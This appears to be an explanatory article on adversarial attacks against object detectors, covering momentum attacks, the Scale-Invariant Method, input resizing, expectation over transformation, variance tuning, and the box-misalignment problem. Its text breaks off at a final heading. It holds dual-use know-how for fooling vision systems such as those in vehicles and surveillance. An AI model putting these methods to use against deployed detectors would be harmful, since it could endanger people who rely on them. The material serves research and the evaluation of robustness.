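# Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attacks on Object Detectors

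## What is an adversarial attack on an object detector, and why does object size matter to it?

An object detector is a neural network that takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class label and a confidence score. Autonomous vehicles, surveillance cameras and inspection systems depend on them. An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly altered to make a model get it wrong. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes attacks that make a detector miss real objects, attacks that make it add boxes where there is no object, and attacks that change the labels on boxes.

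Most tools for such attacks come from image classification, where a model assigns one label to a whole picture. A detector instead has to find and label individual objects, which can differ greatly in size. A street photograph may contain a bus 500 pixels wide and a traffic light 15 pixels wide, and much of a detector's design is meant to handle both. An attacker who wants to disrupt the whole output needs an alteration that works on both.

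### Computing the perturbation

Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. The perturbation budget, ε, is the most that any of these values may change. *A Unified Spatial Alignment Framework for Highly Transferable Transformation-Based Attacks* (Liang and Pun, 2026) sets ε to 10/255, so a value of 120 can end up anywhere between 110 and 130. In symbols, $\lVert x_{adv} - x \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$, where $x$ is the clean image, $x_{adv}$ is the altered one, and the norm is the largest change to any value. The budget doesn't limit how many values change, so the perturbation can cover the entire image, including the background.

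To decide which values to raise and which to lower, the attacker needs a loss $J$, a number that is low when the model's output matches the correct labels $y$. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model's weights. An attack holds the weights fixed and raises the loss by adjusting the image. The simplest version, the fast gradient sign method, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value and moves each value by ε in the direction that increases the loss. Most attacks on detectors in this literature take many small steps instead, and a common recipe adds momentum, which Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, introduced for classifiers:

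$$g_{t+1} = \mu \, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t, y)}{\lVert \nabla_x J(x_t, y) \rVert_1}$$

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{\, x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1}) \,\}$$

Here $x_t$ is the image after $t$ steps, starting from the clean image, and $\nabla_x J$ is the gradient of the loss. Raw gradients vary a lot in magnitude from one step to the next, so each is divided by the sum of its absolute values (the norm with subscript 1) to put them on the same scale. The running total $g_t$ starts at zero and accumulates these scaled gradients. The decay factor μ controls how fast earlier gradients fade. At μ = 1, a common default, they do not fade, and at μ = 0 the method reduces to plain iteration. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, so every pixel value moves by the same step size α regardless of how strongly the loss depends on it.

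The clip moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. Lin, Song and colleagues (2019) include it in the update in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks* (where "scale" refers to pixel intensity, not object size). Dong and colleagues leave it out and set α = ε/T, where T is the number of steps. With that step size, the clip makes no difference, because T steps of ε/T cannot add up to more than ε. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) explains that clipping becomes necessary when the attack starts from a random perturbation and uses an unrestricted step size. Liang and Pun take ten steps of 1/255, which uses up their budget exactly if the sign of a pixel's update never changes.

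All of this requires access to a model's weights. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the weights of the target model. An attacker without them can compute the perturbation on a different model, called the surrogate, and feed the resulting image to the target. Transferability is how well an attack computed on the surrogate works on the target.

Momentum matters mostly for transfer. Dong and colleagues computed perturbations on a classifier called Inception v3 and measured how often they fooled that model and a relative, Inception v4:

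| Method | Success on Inception v3 (white-box) | Success on Inception v4 (transfer) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One step | 72.3% | 28.2% |
| Many steps | 100.0% | 22.8% |
| Many steps with momentum | 100.0% | 48.8% |

Plain iteration works better on the surrogate but worse on the other model. Dong and colleagues describe this as overfitting, because each greedy step exploits peculiarities of the surrogate and the resulting perturbation no longer targets a general weakness. The running total smooths out some of those peculiarities. Another remedy is to average the gradient over altered copies of the image, such as resized ones. Scale-invariant attacks belong to this family of methods.

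The gap between white-box and transfer attacks can be much wider for detectors. Nguyen and colleagues ran the EBAD attack on 500 images, using each of seven detectors in turn as surrogate and as target. A small version of YOLOv3 lost 43.4% of its accuracy score when it served as its own surrogate, but only 4.4% on average when the perturbation came from one of the other six. For DETR, a transformer detector, the two figures were 8.0% and 7.9%. We can therefore infer little from a white-box result about how a detector will fare against an attacker who lacks its weights.

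### From pixels to boxes

Most detectors begin with a backbone, which is usually a network designed for classification, such as VGG or ResNet (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023, *Towards Generic and Controllable Attacks Against Object Detection*). The backbone turns the image into feature maps, which are grids whose cells each hold a list of numbers describing one region of the image. Later layers produce coarser grids. Neighbouring cells might be 4 pixels apart in the image in an early map and 32 pixels apart in a late one. Late maps carry better information about what an object is, but the 15-pixel traffic light is smaller than the spacing of their cells.

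A feature pyramid addresses this by keeping maps at several resolutions and passing information from the coarse maps to the fine ones. It enlarges each coarse map and merges it with the next finer map from the backbone, so the fine maps hold both precise positions and some information about object classes. The detector uses the fine maps to find small objects and the coarse maps to find large ones.

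Small networks called prediction heads run over these maps and output class scores and box coordinates. They produce far more boxes than there are objects, because many neighbouring positions respond to the same object. The last step, non-maximum suppression, removes the duplicates. For each class, it keeps the box with the highest confidence, deletes the boxes that overlap it by more than a set threshold, and repeats with the remaining boxes.

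Detector families differ mainly in how they produce candidate boxes. One-stage detectors such as SSD and the YOLO series predict classes and boxes directly from the feature maps. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first use a region proposal network to find areas likely to contain an object, then classify and refine each proposal. Many detectors of both kinds rely on anchors, which are preset boxes of various shapes and sizes that the heads adjust to fit the objects. Others, such as FCOS, don't use anchors.

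Transformer detectors such as DETR output a set of boxes directly. During training, Hungarian matching pairs each real object with exactly one prediction to minimize the total mismatch. This trains the network to avoid duplicates, so DETR does not need non-maximum suppression.

### One label against thousands of candidates

For a classifier, $J$ compares one prediction with one label. A detector's loss is a sum over many candidate boxes, and each box can contribute several kinds of error:

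$$J = \sum_{n} \left( \lambda_1 J^{class}_n + \lambda_2 J^{object}_n + \lambda_3 J^{box}_n \right)$$

The class term penalises a wrong label. The objectness term, which some detectors omit, penalises errors about whether the box contains any object. The box term measures errors in position, width and height. The detector's designers choose the weights λ. An attacker can use the update above to increase this training loss directly, or build a different loss from some of the same parts.

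Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017) made the first systematic attack of this kind in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, which shows why the number of candidates causes trouble. Their method, Dense Adversary Generation, works on the class scores of Faster R-CNN. It gives every candidate a random wrong label, then minimises the correct class's score minus the wrong label's score, summed over all candidates. After each step it drops the candidates that the detector already misclassifies, so the gradient comes only from those the detector still classifies correctly. It stops when no candidates are left or after 150 steps.

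Changing the image makes the region proposal network suggest a somewhat different set of regions, and the detector may classify the new ones correctly. Xie and colleagues therefore attacked many more proposals than the detector would normally keep. They raised the overlap threshold for deleting duplicates from 0.70 to 0.90, which increased the average number of proposals per image from about 300 to about 3,000. Nearly every plausible box then lay within a few pixels of an attacked one, and errors spread from the attacked boxes to their neighbours. Duplicate removal at the end of the pipeline creates a similar problem. If an attack suppresses only the most confident box around a dog, the detector keeps a slightly worse box that it would otherwise have deleted.

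It worked very well in the white-box setting. On the VOC dataset, the mean average precision of one Faster R-CNN model (a score out of 100, explained below) fell from 69.14 to 5.92. When Xie and colleagues randomly shuffled the values of each perturbation before adding it to the image, the score fell only to 68.68. Shuffling keeps the same values but rearranges them, so the damage came almost entirely from the spatial pattern rather than the amount of noise. Resizing resamples that pattern, which is one reason to expect resizing to matter.

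Whether an attack should target the box terms as well as the class terms is less settled. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, the strongest white-box method was TOG, which combines class, objectness and box errors. With ε = 10/255 and ten steps, it cut Faster R-CNN's score by 55.6% and YOLOv3's by 60.2%. But Li and colleagues point out that the gradients of the different terms do not fully align, so a step that increases the class error may reduce the box error. Simply adding the terms can therefore weaken the attack.

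A second problem, more directly related to size, is that some objects have more candidates than others. In a plain sum, an object with fifty candidates outweighs an object with three, and small objects often have few. Li and colleagues therefore select a fixed number of good candidates for every object, some by overlap and some by confidence, and track them from step to step. Attacks on detectors, unlike attacks on classifiers, must also account for position. The correct answer includes coordinates, so the attacker must adjust the labels whenever they move or resize the image.

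### Scores, size classes and datasets

Measuring an attack's damage requires a rule for when a predicted box counts as correct. The rule uses intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of two boxes divided by the total area they cover. If the true and predicted boxes are both 100 × 100 pixels and the prediction is 10 pixels too far to the right, the overlap is 9,000 pixels, the combined area is 11,000, and the IoU is 0.82. With boxes of 20 × 20 pixels, the same 10-pixel error gives 200 over 600, or 0.33. At the common threshold of 0.5, the large box counts as correct and the small one does not. An attack that only shifts boxes sideways will therefore appear to hurt small objects more.

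Average precision summarises, for one class, what fraction of the detector's boxes are correct as it lowers its confidence threshold to find more objects. Averaging over classes gives mean average precision (mAP), and a stronger attack leaves a lower mAP. AP50 uses an IoU threshold of 0.5. AP50:95 averages over ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, so tighter boxes score higher. *Comparative analysis of deep learning image detection algorithms* lists AP50 as the metric for the VOC dataset and AP50:95 as the primary metric for COCO.

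Papers use "mAP" for both AP at IoU 0.5 and AP50:95, so two mAP figures may not be comparable. For an unattacked Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone on COCO, Nguyen and colleagues report 58.1, apparently at IoU 0.5, while Liang and Pun report 33.7 at AP50:95. Differences in weights and image preparation account for some of that gap, but the difference in metric alone would produce a large one.

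The two standard datasets are PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC), which is older and has 20 classes of everyday objects, and Common Objects in Context (COCO), which has 80. COCO's 2017 edition has 118,287 training images and 5,000 validation images, according to the configuration file distributed by Ultralytics, the company behind several YOLO detectors. Attack papers usually use the validation images or a subset of them. Liang and Pun use all 5,000 and test ten detectors, from SSD to the transformer-based RT-DETR. In *USB*, Shinya credits VOC with enabling much of the early research and says COCO is now the standard partly because it has more objects, especially small ones.

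COCO also reports average precision by object size. An object is small if its area is below 32 × 32 pixels, large if its area is above 96 × 96, and medium in between. According to *COCO detection evaluation metric*, a repost of the dataset's own evaluation page, about 41% of the objects are small, 34% medium and 24% large. Area is the number of pixels inside the object's outline, not its box. A thin object that fills half of a 40 × 40 box covers 800 pixels and counts as small, although its box has a medium area.

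Comparing scores across these classes shows whether size matters under attack. Nguyen and colleagues computed perturbations on two surrogates, a Faster R-CNN and a YOLOv3, and tested them on many detectors. A Faster R-CNN with a deeper backbone lost 27.2% of its score on small objects and 13.5% on large ones. One version of Grounding DINO, a recent detector trained on images together with text, lost 11.9% and 1.5%, respectively. Most models lost more on small objects, but the larger YOLOv3, one of the surrogates, lost slightly more on large ones (22.4% against 20.8%).

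The conclusion that small objects are more vulnerable needs some care, because these percentages are relative losses. Detectors score lower on small objects even without an attack, so the same loss in points is a larger percentage of the score. A fall of six points is 27% of a score of 22 but only 12% of a score of 50. The percentages therefore do not by themselves show that a perturbation lowers the small-object score by more points.

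### How size selects a feature map

The original feature pyramid design contains an explicit formula for size. For a proposed box of width $w$ and height $h$, in pixels, the detector takes features from

$$\text{level} = \left\lfloor 4 + \log_2\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{wh}}{224}\right) \right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. The code of PyTorch's vision library implements the same rule with the same constants, 224 and 4. The number 224 is the side length, in pixels, of the images on which classification backbones traditionally train, and a box of that size goes to level 4. Each halving of the box moves it one level down, to a map with twice the resolution. In the usual arrangement with levels 2 to 5, this gives:

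| Level | Side of the box, √(wh) | Spacing of map cells, in image pixels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | below 112 | 4 |
| 3 | 112 to just under 224 | 8 |
| 4 | 224 to just under 448 | 16 |
| 5 | 448 and above | 32 |

For an object 105 pixels across, the ratio 105/224 is 0.469, and its base-2 logarithm is −1.09. Adding 4 gives 2.91, which rounds down to level 2. If the image is enlarged by a factor of 1.1, the object measures 115.5 pixels, the sum becomes 3.04, and the object goes to level 3. Although the object is now larger, it spans about 14 cells on level 3, down from about 26 on level 2.

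Enlarging an object by ten per cent, which a human viewer would barely notice, can change which feature map the detector uses to classify the object and refine its box. It then also changes the path the gradient takes back to the pixels. An attacker who averages gradients over resized copies therefore gets information about different parts of the surrogate from the two sizes.

Enlarging an image by a factor of 1.1 leaves most objects on the same level. Only boxes about 102 to 112, 204 to 224, or 407 to 448 pixels across move to another. The levels also share a backbone, and the coarse maps feed the fine ones, so a perturbation that damages level 2 may well do some harm on level 3. The sizes in the formula are measured on the image as it enters the network, after any resizing by the detector, whereas COCO's limits of 32 and 96 pixels apply to the original image and are used only for scoring.

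The formula applies only to two-stage detectors with this kind of pyramid, such as the common versions of Faster R-CNN. One-stage detectors with anchors match each object to the preset boxes that fit it well, so the object's size still influences which map handles it, but the cut-offs differ. SSD uses anchor sizes fixed in advance, while YOLOv4 learns its own during training. DETR uses Hungarian matching to pair objects with predictions and has no size threshold. Enlarging an object from 105 to 115.5 pixels can therefore move it to a new map in the surrogate without causing a comparable switch in the target.

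## What does "scale-invariant" mean in an adversarial attack?

The best-known attack with "scale-invariant" in its name, the Scale-Invariant Method (SIM) of Lin and colleagues, uses intensity scaling. It multiplies pixel values by a factor, which makes the picture dimmer or fainter but leaves every object the same size. Enlarging an object from 105 to 115.5 pixels, as in the feature pyramid example above, is spatial scaling. Because both go by the same name, it is easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about the other.

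The word "invariant" is ambiguous too. An output is invariant if it stays the same when the input changes in a given way. In SIM, Lin and colleagues assume that the surrogate's loss hardly changes when they scale the pixel values. People who work on detectors usually mean that a perturbation should keep working on objects of different sizes. The first kind of invariance is a property of the surrogate that the attacker exploits. It doesn't guarantee the second kind, which the attacker wants the perturbation to have.

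### The Scale-Invariant Method

SIM starts from an analogy with training. A network's weights adapt to a set of examples, and with too few examples the network overfits. An adversarial image adapts to a set of models, and with a single surrogate it overfits to that surrogate. More surrogates would help, but the attacker would have to obtain and run each one. Lin and colleagues instead derive extra models from the one they have, using two definitions:

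- A *loss-preserving transformation* is a change $T$ to the image for which $J(T(x), y) \approx J(x, y)$, whatever the image $x$.
- *Model augmentation* means treating "transform, then classify" as a new model. If $f$ is the original classifier, the new one is $f'(x) = f(T(x))$.

The new model needs no training and has about the same loss as the original, but its gradients can differ, which makes it useful to an attacker.

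For SIM, the transformation is division by a power of two, $S_i(x) = x/2^i$. The attack maximises the average loss over $m$ copies:

$$\max_{x_{adv}} \; \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=0}^{m-1} J(S_i(x_{adv}), y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x_{adv} - x \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

With the usual five copies, the factors are 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. (The formula in the paper sums up to $m$ rather than $m-1$, which would give one copy too many, but the paper's algorithm stops at $m-1$.)

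Lin and colleagues tested the assumption on 1,000 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs for classification. They multiplied the pixel values by various factors and found that the average loss stayed stable for factors from 0.1 to 1.3. That range covers four of the five copies, but they did not test the smallest factor, 1/16 (0.0625). A stable average is also weaker evidence than the definition requires, since the loss could rise on some images and fall on others.

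The full algorithm adds the copies to the momentum update described earlier. At each step it does the following:

1. Move the image a little way along the accumulated gradient, to $x_t + \alpha \mu g_t$. This look-ahead is Nesterov's accelerated gradient, the paper's other contribution.
2. Divide the result by 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and compute the gradient of the loss through each copy.
3. Average the five gradients, and use the average in the momentum update in place of the single gradient.

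SIM works without the look-ahead, and many later papers combine it with plain momentum. The size of the look-ahead depends on how the gradient is normalised. A 299 × 299 colour image has 268,203 values, so dividing a gradient by the sum of its absolute values leaves entries with an average magnitude of about 1/268,203, and the look-ahead barely moves the image. Torchattacks, a library of attacks for PyTorch, divides by the mean absolute value instead, which makes the look-ahead comparable in size to an ordinary step.

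### Darker or greyer

The effect of $x/2^i$ on an image depends on which colour zero represents. Torchattacks stores pixel values from 0 to 1, so zero is black and division darkens the image. But the Inception classifiers, on which much of this work relies, take values from −1 to 1, according to a comment in *attack.py*, the official code for a different attack. On that scale, zero is mid-grey, so division fades the image towards grey.

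Dividing pixel values of 200 and 40 by 16 gives 12.5 and 2.5 on the scale that starts at black. On the scale centred on grey, the same division gives about 132 and 122 once the results are converted back to ordinary pixel values. Both reduce the difference between the pixels from 160 to 10, which lowers the contrast, but the first darkens the picture while the second lightens a dark one. Inception receives values centred on grey, so an implementation that divides them in that form lowers contrast rather than brightness. A loss that is stable under one kind of division need not be stable under the other.

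### How much each copy contributes

The copies do not count equally. By the chain rule, the gradient through copy $i$ is

$$\nabla_x \, J(x/2^i, y) = \frac{1}{2^i} \, (\nabla J)(x/2^i, y)$$

where $(\nabla J)(x/2^i, y)$ is the underlying gradient, taken with respect to the scaled copy's own pixels. Suppose that the underlying gradients are equal. The five contributions are then in the ratio 16 : 8 : 4 : 2 : 1, and the unscaled copy supplies 16/31 of the sum, or about 52%. The copy at 1/16 supplies about 3%. Torchattacks takes the gradient at the unscaled image, so the factor applies there.

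Equal underlying gradients are only a convenient assumption, and they don't fit well with invariance. Suppose the loss were exactly invariant, so that $J(x/2^i, y) = J(x, y)$ for every image. Differentiating both sides with respect to $x$ gives the contribution of copy $i$ on the left and the ordinary gradient on the right. Every copy would therefore contribute the same gradient, the average would equal the gradient of the unscaled image, and SIM would gain nothing from five times the computation. The method needs the gradient to change noticeably between copies while the loss changes little, but the test on 1,000 images measured only the loss.

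The choice of factors has also drawn criticism. Wang, Ying and colleagues (2023), in *Boost Adversarial Transferability by Uniform Scale and Mix Mask Method*, computed perturbations on Inception v3 and tested them on five other classifiers. SIM's success rose up to about five copies and then fell. Their explanation is that the later copies are nearly black (they use the scale from 0 to 1), so the gradients from them do harm. They propose evenly spaced factors between a lower limit $L$ and an upper limit $H$:

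$$\text{factor}_i = L + i \cdot \frac{H-L}{m-1}, \qquad i = 0, \dots, m-1$$

A lower limit of 0.1 worked best among values from 0 to 0.3, and Lin and colleagues' stable range also starts there. The upper limit mattered less, except that $H = 1$, which includes the unscaled image, did worse than smaller values. Even spacing performed about as well as SIM with up to five copies, and it kept improving with more copies while SIM declined.

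The explanation is plausible, but the chain rule gives some reason to doubt it. If the underlying gradients were equal, a sixth copy at 1/32 would supply 1/63 of the sum, under 2%, which seems too little to spoil an attack. Perhaps the underlying gradients grow as the image darkens, or perhaps the implementation differs. The algorithm that Wang and colleagues print for their own method takes the gradient with respect to the altered copy rather than the original image, which drops the chain-rule factor and gives a nearly black copy the same weight as any other. If they ran SIM that way too, its decline is weaker evidence about the original formula.

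### Transfer between classifiers

Wang and colleagues also measured how often each attack fooled other classifiers. Every attack used Inception v3 as the surrogate, a budget of 16/255, ten steps with momentum and 1,000 ImageNet images. The Diverse Input Method (DIM) randomly resizes the image. US-MM combines the evenly spaced factors with masks made from other images.

| Target model | DIM | SIM, five copies | US-MM |
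| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inception v4 | 39.1% | 67.3% | 92.8% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 34.4% | 64.5% | 93.0% |
| VGG16 | 48.4% | 69.3% | 91.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 40.3% | 64.6% | 89.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 42.7% | 68.5% | 91.5% |

SIM beats DIM by more than 20 points on every target, but the methods use different amounts of computation. At each step, standard DIM computes one gradient, SIM computes five, and US-MM computes fifteen. Some of the gap between SIM and DIM may come from averaging more gradients rather than from the choice of transformation.

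Subtracting one study's figures from another's is also an unreliable way to measure what the copies add. DIM with momentum reached 39.1% on Inception v4 here, while Dong and colleagues got 48.8% with momentum alone. The choice of images and model weights can evidently change a result more than some methods do.

Lin and colleagues also combined SIM with DIM and a third method, which averages over slightly shifted images. Wang and He (2021), in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning*, compared this combination with momentum alone. The attack's success rate rose from 43.6% to 85.4% on Inception v4, and from 13.1% to 64.1% on a version of Inception v3 trained on adversarial examples as a defence. The gains are large, but they come from the three methods together, and all the targets are classifiers.

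### Resizing the image instead

DIM is the basic example of spatial scaling. Cihang Xie, who also led the work on Dense Adversary Generation described above, introduced it with colleagues for classifiers. At each step, the official code takes a 299 × 299 image and leaves it unchanged with probability 0.5. Otherwise it picks a random whole number between 299 and 329, enlarges the image to that size, and places it at a random position in a 330 × 330 frame padded with zeros, which are mid-grey on this code's scale. It then computes the network's loss on the padded image and backpropagates the gradient to the original pixels.

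Resizing and padding are linear operations on the pixel values, so we can write them as a matrix $R$. The chain rule then gives

$$\nabla_x \, J(Rx, y) = R^{\mathsf T} \, (\nabla J)(Rx, y)$$

In SIM, the gradient at a pixel of the copy returns to the same pixel, multiplied by a constant, whereas here it moves to a different position. This code uses nearest-neighbour enlargement, which repeats some rows and columns, and each repeated pixel receives the sum of the gradients from everywhere it appears. Gradients that fall on the padding are lost.

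The range of sizes is narrow. Images grow by at most a factor of 1.10, from 299 to 329 pixels, and never shrink. By comparison, the bus in the introduction's street photograph was about 33 times as wide as the traffic light. Still, even this range can move an object between feature maps. Suppose an attacker applied the same factors to images entering a Faster R-CNN with a feature pyramid. An object 105 pixels across would switch from level 2 to level 3 once it reached 112 pixels, which happens for the 11 largest of the 31 possible sizes. Since half the steps use no resizing, the object would land on level 3 in about 18% of steps. With SIM, it would stay on level 2 in every copy, assuming the region proposal network still finds the object and draws the same box.

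Descriptions of DIM differ on whether it shrinks or enlarges objects. *AugTrans* (Pandey, Mi and colleagues, 2026), which presents an attack that fits the resizing to the objects in the image, gives DIM's resizing factors as 0.875 to 1.00. Those factors would shrink objects, whereas the official code enlarges them. Results for "DIM" on a detector may therefore depend on which version someone ran.

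### Averaging over any transformation

Both methods are special cases of a general idea, expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye, Engstrom, Ilyas and Kwok introduced in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2018). They wanted physical objects that would fool a classifier from many viewpoints. The attacker chooses a distribution $\mathcal{T}$ of transformations and maximises the expected loss:

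$$\max_{x_{adv}} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{T}} \left[ J(t(x_{adv}), y) \right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x_{adv} - x \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

This is the version for an attack that only needs to make the model wrong. The original aims for a chosen wrong label, and it limits the expected difference between the two images after the transformation. In practice the attacker cannot compute the expectation exactly, so each step draws $n$ transformations and averages their gradients:

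$$\nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{T}} \left[ J(t(x), y) \right] \approx \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla_x J(t_k(x), y)$$

SIM fits this pattern by applying the same five fixed divisions at every step. DIM draws one random transformation per step, so the averaging happens over many steps, and through momentum if the attacker uses it. EOT addresses object size only if $\mathcal{T}$ includes resizing.

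A "scale-invariant" attack is not guaranteed to work at every size. The attacker maximises an average, which can be high even if the perturbation fails at some sizes. The average also covers only the sizes in $\mathcal{T}$, so an attack that averages over factors from 1.0 to 1.1 may not work when the image is resized to half its original size. For a detector, $y$ must also change with $t$, since it includes box coordinates.

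### Two unrelated uses of the name

*Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) presents an attack called SI-PGD. "Scale" here means the scale of the logits, the raw class scores that a classifier turns into probabilities. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant doesn't change the classifier's decisions, but it can shrink the usual gradient to zero. SI-PGD therefore uses the angles between the network's final features and its class weights, which the constant doesn't affect.

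In *ScAR*, Lu and Radha (2023) attack a detector by resizing the objects themselves, not by adding a pixel perturbation that has to survive resizing. They enlarge or shrink objects in the three-dimensional point clouds of LiDAR sensors, which measure distance with laser pulses. On the KITTI driving dataset, this lowers the average precision of a detector called Second from 74.97 to 19.42.

### A claim without the evidence behind it

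In their review of earlier attacks, Pandey and colleagues cite Wang and He's variance tuning paper for two claims it does not support. They write that Wang and He "introduced scale-invariant attacks through multi-scale feature aggregation", which means combining losses, gradients or features from several resolutions into one attack objective. They also write that this work showed scale invariance to be particularly important for object detection, where objects appear at various sizes. The error matters because such work would be a founding result for the whole subject.

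Variance tuning tackles the same overfitting problem by looking at images close to the current one. At each step, Wang and He make $N$ noisy copies of the image and compute

$$V(x) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \nabla J(x + r_k, y) - \nabla J(x, y)$$

Each $r_k$ is random noise, drawn independently for every pixel value from a range of ±βε. With their settings of $N = 20$, $\beta = 1.5$ and a budget of 16/255, the noise reaches ±24/255. They call $V$ the gradient variance, although it is a difference between an average gradient and a single one, not a variance in the usual statistical sense. The next step adds $V$ to its own gradient before normalising:

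$$g_{t+1} = \mu \, g_t + \frac{\nabla J(x_t, y) + V(x_{t-1})}{\lVert \nabla J(x_t, y) + V(x_{t-1}) \rVert_1}$$

If both terms referred to the same image, the single gradient would cancel and leave the average over the noisy copies. Each pixel value changes by at most 1.6/255 between steps, so the sum is probably close to that average. In effect, the attack follows the slope of a small neighbourhood rather than of one point, so it depends less on local quirks of the surrogate.

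Variance tuning works well on classifiers. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, adding it to momentum raised the attack success rate from 43.6% to 71.7% on Inception v4 and from 13.1% to 32.8% on the defended version of Inception v3. White-box success stayed at 100%. Variance tuning requires 20 extra gradients per step.

In Wang and He's paper, scaling appears only in methods developed by others. They describe SIM, which they credit to Lin and colleagues, and give its factors as $1/2^i$. They also combine variance tuning with SIM and with DIM, and report that the tuning generally adds 10 to 30 points to the success rates of the attacks they build on. This supports the claim that variance tuning improves attacks that use intensity scaling or random resizing when both surrogate and target are ImageNet classifiers.

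It does not support the other parts of the claim. SIM came from Lin and colleagues, not Wang and He. Wang and He's attack does not combine features or gradients from different resolutions, because every noisy copy is the same size as the original. They also tested no detectors, so they could not have shown that scale invariance matters especially for detection. It may still matter, but showing that would require experiments on detectors. Pandey and colleagues cite Lin and colleagues only for Nesterov's method and leave out SIM, the scale-invariant method in the same paper. None of this affects the scores Pandey and colleagues measured for their own attack.

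Variance tuning can be applied to object detectors as well as classifiers. ARES, a separate software toolkit, includes a function for attacking detectors in its variance-tuning code. Such an attack would not test scale invariance, because adding noise to an image does not change the size of the objects in it.

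## Why does resizing an image cause trouble for attacks on detectors but not on classifiers?

If a photograph of a dog is enlarged by ten per cent, the classifier label "dog" is still correct. Attackers of classifiers can therefore resize images freely, and *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review, lists resizing and padding among the transformations that significantly improve transfer. A detector's label also includes the coordinates of a box around the dog, and enlarging the photograph makes those coordinates wrong. Liang and Pun argue that many transformation-based attacks fail on detectors because they transform the image but keep the old boxes.

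### Where the gradient goes wrong

These attacks follow the averaged gradient of expectation over transformation, here with $N$ copies:

$$\bar{\mu} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \nabla_x J\big(f(T_k(x)),\, y\big)$$

Here $f$ is the surrogate and $T_k$ is the transformation for copy $k$. Liang and Pun split each transformation into two parts, $T = T_s \circ T_n$. The non-spatial part $T_n$ changes pixel values in place, for instance by dimming the image or adding noise. The spatial part $T_s$ then moves the image content.

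A good classifier is roughly invariant to $T_s$, so its output still matches $y$. A good detector is roughly equivariant, which means that its output changes in the same way as its input:

$$f(T_s(x)) \approx T_s(f(x))$$

If the dog moves 50 pixels to the right, so should the predicted box. Putting this into the average gives

$$\bar{\mu} \approx \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \nabla_x J\big(T_s(f(T_n(x))),\, y\big)$$

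After resizing, the loss compares the shifted predictions with the original labels, a problem Liang and Pun call spatial misalignment. SIM doesn't have this problem because it scales only intensity, so its $T_s$ is the identity.

### Two boxes

Suppose an attacker enlarges an image by a factor of 1.1 and keeps the top-left corner fixed, which multiplies every coordinate by 1.1. The ranges below apply horizontally and vertically.

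| Object | Old box | Correct box after enlargement | IoU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24 × 24, centred at (500, 500) | 488 to 512 | 536.8 to 563.2 | 0 |
| 400 × 400, centred at (300, 300) | 100 to 500 | 110 to 550 | 0.75 |

The small object no longer overlaps its old box, and the gap between them is almost 25 pixels. The large object still overlaps its old box by 152,100 pixels, out of a combined area of 201,500.

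Position matters here as well as size, since objects far from the fixed corner move further. But the small object would lose its label even at (300, 300), where its new box would start at 316.8 and its old one end at 312. In general, with an enlargement factor $s$, a box of width $w$ whose centre is a distance $c$ from the left edge loses all overlap when

$$\frac{w}{c} \le \frac{2(s-1)}{s+1}$$

For $s = 1.1$, the right-hand side is 0.095, so at $c = 500$ any box narrower than about 48 pixels no longer overlaps its original label after resizing. The same limit applies to a box's height and its distance from the top. A 24-pixel square box centred at (50, 50) would still have an IoU of 0.47 with its original label.

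Small objects suffer because of the displacement, while the growth itself does little harm. *Object Detection in Aerial Images in Scarce Data Regimes* (2023) points out that when the sides of two boxes differ by a ratio $r$, their IoU is at most $1/r^2$. For $r = 1.1$ that is 0.83, whatever the object's size.

### What the old boxes do to the attack

A detector's training loss depends on which candidates count as objects. Wang, Yang and colleagues explain in *A Normalized Gaussian Wasserstein Distance for Tiny Object Detection* (2021) that the region proposal network of Faster R-CNN generally counts an anchor as an object if its IoU with a labelled box is above 0.7, and as background if its IoU with every labelled box is below 0.3. Anchors in between do not enter the loss. An anchor that fits the enlarged large object perfectly has an IoU of 0.75 with the old box, so it still counts as an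 object, but an anchor that fits the small object in its new position counts as background.

That reverses the attack on the small object. With a cross-entropy loss on an object-or-background score, the derivative of the loss with respect to the raw score is $p - y$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of an object and $y$ is 1 for an object and 0 for background. If the surrogate is 90% confident that the object is there, the correct label gives a derivative of −0.1, so the attack raises the loss by lowering the score. The wrong label gives +0.9, so raising the loss makes the detector *more* confident, and the derivative is nine times as large in magnitude.

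Meanwhile, anchors over the old box still count as objects although the small object is no longer there, so the attack tries to make that area look even less like an object. That area corresponds to roughly pixels 444 to 465 in the original image, which may be plain background. Averaging over many random sizes doesn't remove the error, because the gradient from each resized copy is mapped back to the original pixels. Every copy in which the small object has moved completely outside its labeled box therefore pushes the object's pixels in the wrong direction.

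The box term causes less trouble. A plain IoU loss has no gradient when two boxes don't overlap, so it would contribute nothing for the small object. For the large object, it pushes the predicted edges away from slightly wrong coordinates, which probably still does some damage.

All this implies that misalignment weakens an attack most on small objects. Liang and Pun do not break their scores down by object size, so their experiments do not test that prediction.

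### Spatial Alignment

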